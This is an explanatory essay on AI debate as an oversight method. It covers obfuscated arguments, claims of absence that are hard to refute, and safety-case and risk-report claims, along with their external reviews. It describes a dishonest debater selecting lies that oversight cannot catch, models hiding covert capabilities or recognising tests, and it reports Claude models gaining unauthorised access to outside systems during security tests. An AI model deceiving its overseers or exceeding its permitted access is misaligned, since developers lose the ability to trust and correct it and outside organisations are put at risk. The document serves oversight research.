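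Developers could instead require Alice to produce evidence, much as the law required the shipping company to measure the noise. If she has to run an agreed set of tests and file every result, the judge knows that a report should exist and can hold a missing one against her without guessing whether she has it. But the judge learns only what the tests can detect.

Grossman suggests another approach when a seller can't easily describe or prove a product's quality. A carmaker can't show every buyer how well it built a car, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers should be suspicious of a carmaker that offers less than full cover.

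Alice could give a similar warranty in a debate. Suppose she gets 5 points for saying that a program has no bug but loses 100 if anyone finds one within a year. The claim is worth making only if she thinks the chance of this is below 5%. The penalty gives her a reason to be careful even if she knows of no particular bug, and the judge doesn't need to interpret her silence. However, the developers would have to wait a year for part of the training signal, and Alice would lose no points for a backdoor that nobody found in that time.

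## How often such claims arise in overseeing AI

Whether logs, proofs and warranties are worth the resources they require depends partly on how often an opponent would otherwise face a false claim it can't refute. The evidence on that is indirect. To measure it directly, researchers would need a representative sample of the questions people want AI systems to answer, a capable debater trained to lie about them, and an independent way to know the right answers. They could then count how many lies the opponent failed to refute.

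UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda for its Alignment Project, calls for a dataset of "debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use this strategy", meaning obfuscated arguments. The agenda lists this among established problems but cites no finished dataset. Even a good dataset wouldn't show how common such questions are, because researchers would have picked them for being hard.

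### What the physics questions can show

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, "as far as we can tell", they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They had picked questions tricky enough to debate, which excluded those with obvious answers, so this result doesn't establish a rate of 100% for questions in general. They linked worked examples for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and they judged for themselves whether the flaws were hard to find.

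If 20 randomly chosen physics puzzles all allowed such an argument, one could be fairly confident only that at least 86% of similar puzzles did. The result would provide little evidence about how often such arguments arise in reviewing code or research plans.

The puzzles in the sample allow obfuscation even though they involve no cryptography or enormous calculation. This counts against the hope that the problem is confined to questions like factoring.

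Barnes and Christiano also expected the problem to arise in an AI system under two conditions. First, the model has learned concepts that let it answer a question quickly but don't help it find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Second, the model either can't reliably check any argument that a person could follow, or can check one but can't convince the judge of this. So how often the problem arises depends on how far a model's way of reaching answers differs from arguments people can follow, and it could become more common as models develop more concepts that people lack. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough for debate to verify, but didn't estimate how many.

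### Debates that last only a few turns

Experiments with current models could miss the problem even if it becomes common later. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models can't keep up a slightly adversarial exchange for more than a couple of turns before their accuracy decays. People can debate for hours and trade dozens or hundreds of points. He concludes that today's experiments don't yet cover the superintelligent systems he is worried about.

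Short debates can hide the problem because the error in an obfuscated argument is harder to find when the argument has more levels. In the recipe from formal logic, for example, Bob has a one in four chance of guessing the false assertion after two levels, but only about one in a million after twenty. If models can't keep track of an argument beyond two levels, a liar can't yet hide an error this way, and an experiment may suggest that debate handles such arguments well.

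Short debates can also make the method look worse than it is. An honest debater who loses track of the argument can't trace a false claim to a step the judge can check.

Alice needs only one turn to make a single claim such as "this program has no bug." If today's experiments understate the problem for such claims, the liars' limited skill is a more likely reason than the shortness of the debates.

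### The claims in a safety case

Another approach is to look at what people would have to believe before trusting an advanced system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The agent does one or two weeks of human work in perhaps 12 hours in an offline data centre, then sends back something like a research paper. The argument that this is safe has four main claims.

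The sketch doesn't classify them by how an opponent could refute them. The last column below is an interpretation based on the four kinds of claim introduced at the start, and some entries are debatable.

| Claim in the safety case | What would refute it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached a near-equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing strategy | A strategy that earns clearly more | Hidden refutation |
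| In any near-equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases | A near-equilibrium with more mistakes | No known short refutation |
| The share of mistakes stays below a limit during use | A sample of the system's work with too many mistakes | Hidden refutation, available only once use has begun |
| Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | A short series of mistakes that would | Hidden refutation |

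The second claim is the hardest to refute. Bob would have to show that some pair of strategies is a near-equilibrium, meaning that neither side has a much better strategy, which is also a claim of absence. He could more easily attack the mathematical proof behind the claim, as researchers did with prover-estimator debate, whose main theorem was wrong in its first version. But a mistake in a proof doesn't show that the theorem's conclusion is false.

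### The claims in a company's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns real models, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. One section makes eight claims about *misalignment* (aims or behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) in high-stakes settings. The table again gives an interpretation that isn't Anthropic's, and it states each claim flatly, leaving out words such as "unlikely".

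| Claim in the risk report | What would refute it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The models have no strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine oversight on purpose | A demonstration of a model doing so | Hidden refutation |
| Known misalignment will do little harm | No single case settles the expected total | No known short refutation |
| The models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about | Conduct or internal evidence that reveals it | Hidden or private refutation |
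| Unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts will do little harm | An input that sets off disastrous behaviour | Hidden refutation |
| Safeguards would stop catastrophic harm (two claims, for different types of misalignment) | An attack that gets past them | Hidden refutation |
| The report considers every important route to disaster | A serious route that it leaves out | Hidden refutation |
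| Deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk | A backdoor, or a record of someone planting one | Hidden or private refutation |

None of the twelve claims in the two tables has a refutation that is easy to find. Eleven are claims that something doesn't exist or won't happen, such as a better strategy, a covert capability or a successful attack. The twelfth is about misalignment that Anthropic already knows of.

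Eleven out of twelve is not an estimate for AI oversight in general, because an argument for safety has to conclude that nothing terrible will happen, so its main claims have to be about the absence of something. The supporting details can be much easier to check, and refutations of them can be very short. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer.

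Correcting that error did not settle the report's main claim, that the risk was very low. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but still agreed with the claim, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

Putting the word "unlikely" back makes the claims even harder to refute. Seven of the eight claims in the August report are about a probability or an expected amount of harm, and one bad incident doesn't disprove a claim that harm is unlikely. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra also thinks no one has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

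### "We would have detected it"

The claim about covert capabilities supports several of the others. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment, but as with bugs, how much this should reassure a judge depends on the detection rate. A judge who starts with a 10% suspicion should lower it to about 1% if Anthropic would notice such misalignment 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if models can hide it well enough that Anthropic would notice 20% of the time. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

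In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

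The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. An opponent in that position can point out gaps in an argument but can't find logs that the report leaves out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The reviewers saw some examples that the public version omits, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public couldn't have made that criticism, so a refutation can be available to one opponent but not another.

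Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed. The scan had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and Anthropic disclosed these in July. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found more transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

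Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

One transcript of a fifth incident would refute the new claim, but only someone with access to the transcripts, such as Anthropic, could look for it. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, though a search that caught only half of all incidents would still do so one time in 16. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so the search could be worse at finding other kinds of incident. The fourth was found only because Anthropic was preparing records for an outside reviewer, which is some evidence that disclosure helps even before the reviewer reads anything.

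### Everyday questions

People mostly ask AI systems for things that are easier to check than whether a model is safe. They can run a program, look up a fact or repeat a measurement. They can also replace many hard claims with easier ones, for example by asking for a proof that a program meets a specification instead of asking whether it has any bugs.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* gives two sample tasks whose wording affects how easily developers can check the answers. In one, the agent has to improve a technique for training neural networks, judged by a stated measure, so developers can repeat the measurement. In the other, it has to say what rule would be "appropriate" for storing context in a piece of software. If developers asked instead for the rule that handled 1,000 test requests fastest, they could check the answer by running the competing rules, but they would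 learn less about how the rules handle other requests.

Some routine questions are hard to reword. In the sketch, the debaters would argue over questions such as whether an action is "the right next action" for a research task. Saying yes comes close to claiming that the action is the best available, and the question could come up at every step of the agent's work.

How often such claims arise affects how useful debate is, as well as how safe it is. According to the sketch, the protocol it relies on, prover-estimator debate, wouldn't be very useful if debaters had only unstable arguments for a large share of the questions people care about.

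The share of easily checked questions may also fall. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to keep extending training from tasks with verifiable results to fuzzier ones that call for intuition and planning. UK AISI is asking for benchmarks on research advice, which often has no single verifiable answer. It also wants realistic tasks that stand in for future alignment problems and on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. It isn't aware of any earlier work on this.

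### When the liar chooses

Suppose developers manage to measure the frequency and find that Bob would be unable to refute a lie about 1% of claims. If Alice lied at random, she would get away with it one time in 100. But a research paper might contain 200 claims. At that rate, Bob would be unable to refute a lie about roughly two of them, and Alice may need to lie about only one.

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being safe to lie about, the chance that at least one of the 200 is safe is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A much lower frequency helps, but less than one might expect:

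| Claims Alice can choose from | Chance of a safe lie if 1% are irrefutable | Chance if 0.1% are irrefutable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

The claims in one paper probably aren't independent. If they all concern the same program, Bob may be able to refute lies about all of them or about none, in which case the chance that at least one lie is safe falls back to 1%. Alice may also have little use for most of the lies. If only 20 of the 200 would help her, the chance that at least one of those is safe is 18%.

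She also has to know which lie is safe. Suppose she recognises 90% of the safe ones but mistakes 5% of the others for safe. Out of 200 claims she would then pick out about 12, of which fewer than two are safe, so a random choice among them would succeed about 15% of the time. That is 15 times the success rate of lying at random, but most attempts would still fail and might alert the developers.

Training can select lies that Bob can't cheaply refute, even if Alice never plans it, just as it can select bugs that escape his search. Irving describes something similar in Go, where a program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns bad habits that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. The frequency of such lies measured before training could therefore be far lower than their frequency after it.

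How much this matters depends on the damage that one lie can do. If the safety case works, debate training limits only the average share of mistakes, so the sketch restricts the system to *low-stakes* uses, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most damage that any single decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions before the system is retrained, then ρ*k* must be small compared with everything at stake. For example, if a decision can cost at most $1,000 and developers retrain after every 100 decisions, they can lose at most $100,000 before a correction. That loss would be tolerable in a $100 million project but not in one worth $200,000.

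Resetting the offline data centre after each job helps keep ρ small because it limits how many actions the agent can coordinate. But if accepting the false claim "this code has no backdoor" could give an AI system control of the company's computers, ρ is very large. Even one mistake in a million might then be too many if Alice can choose where it occurs.
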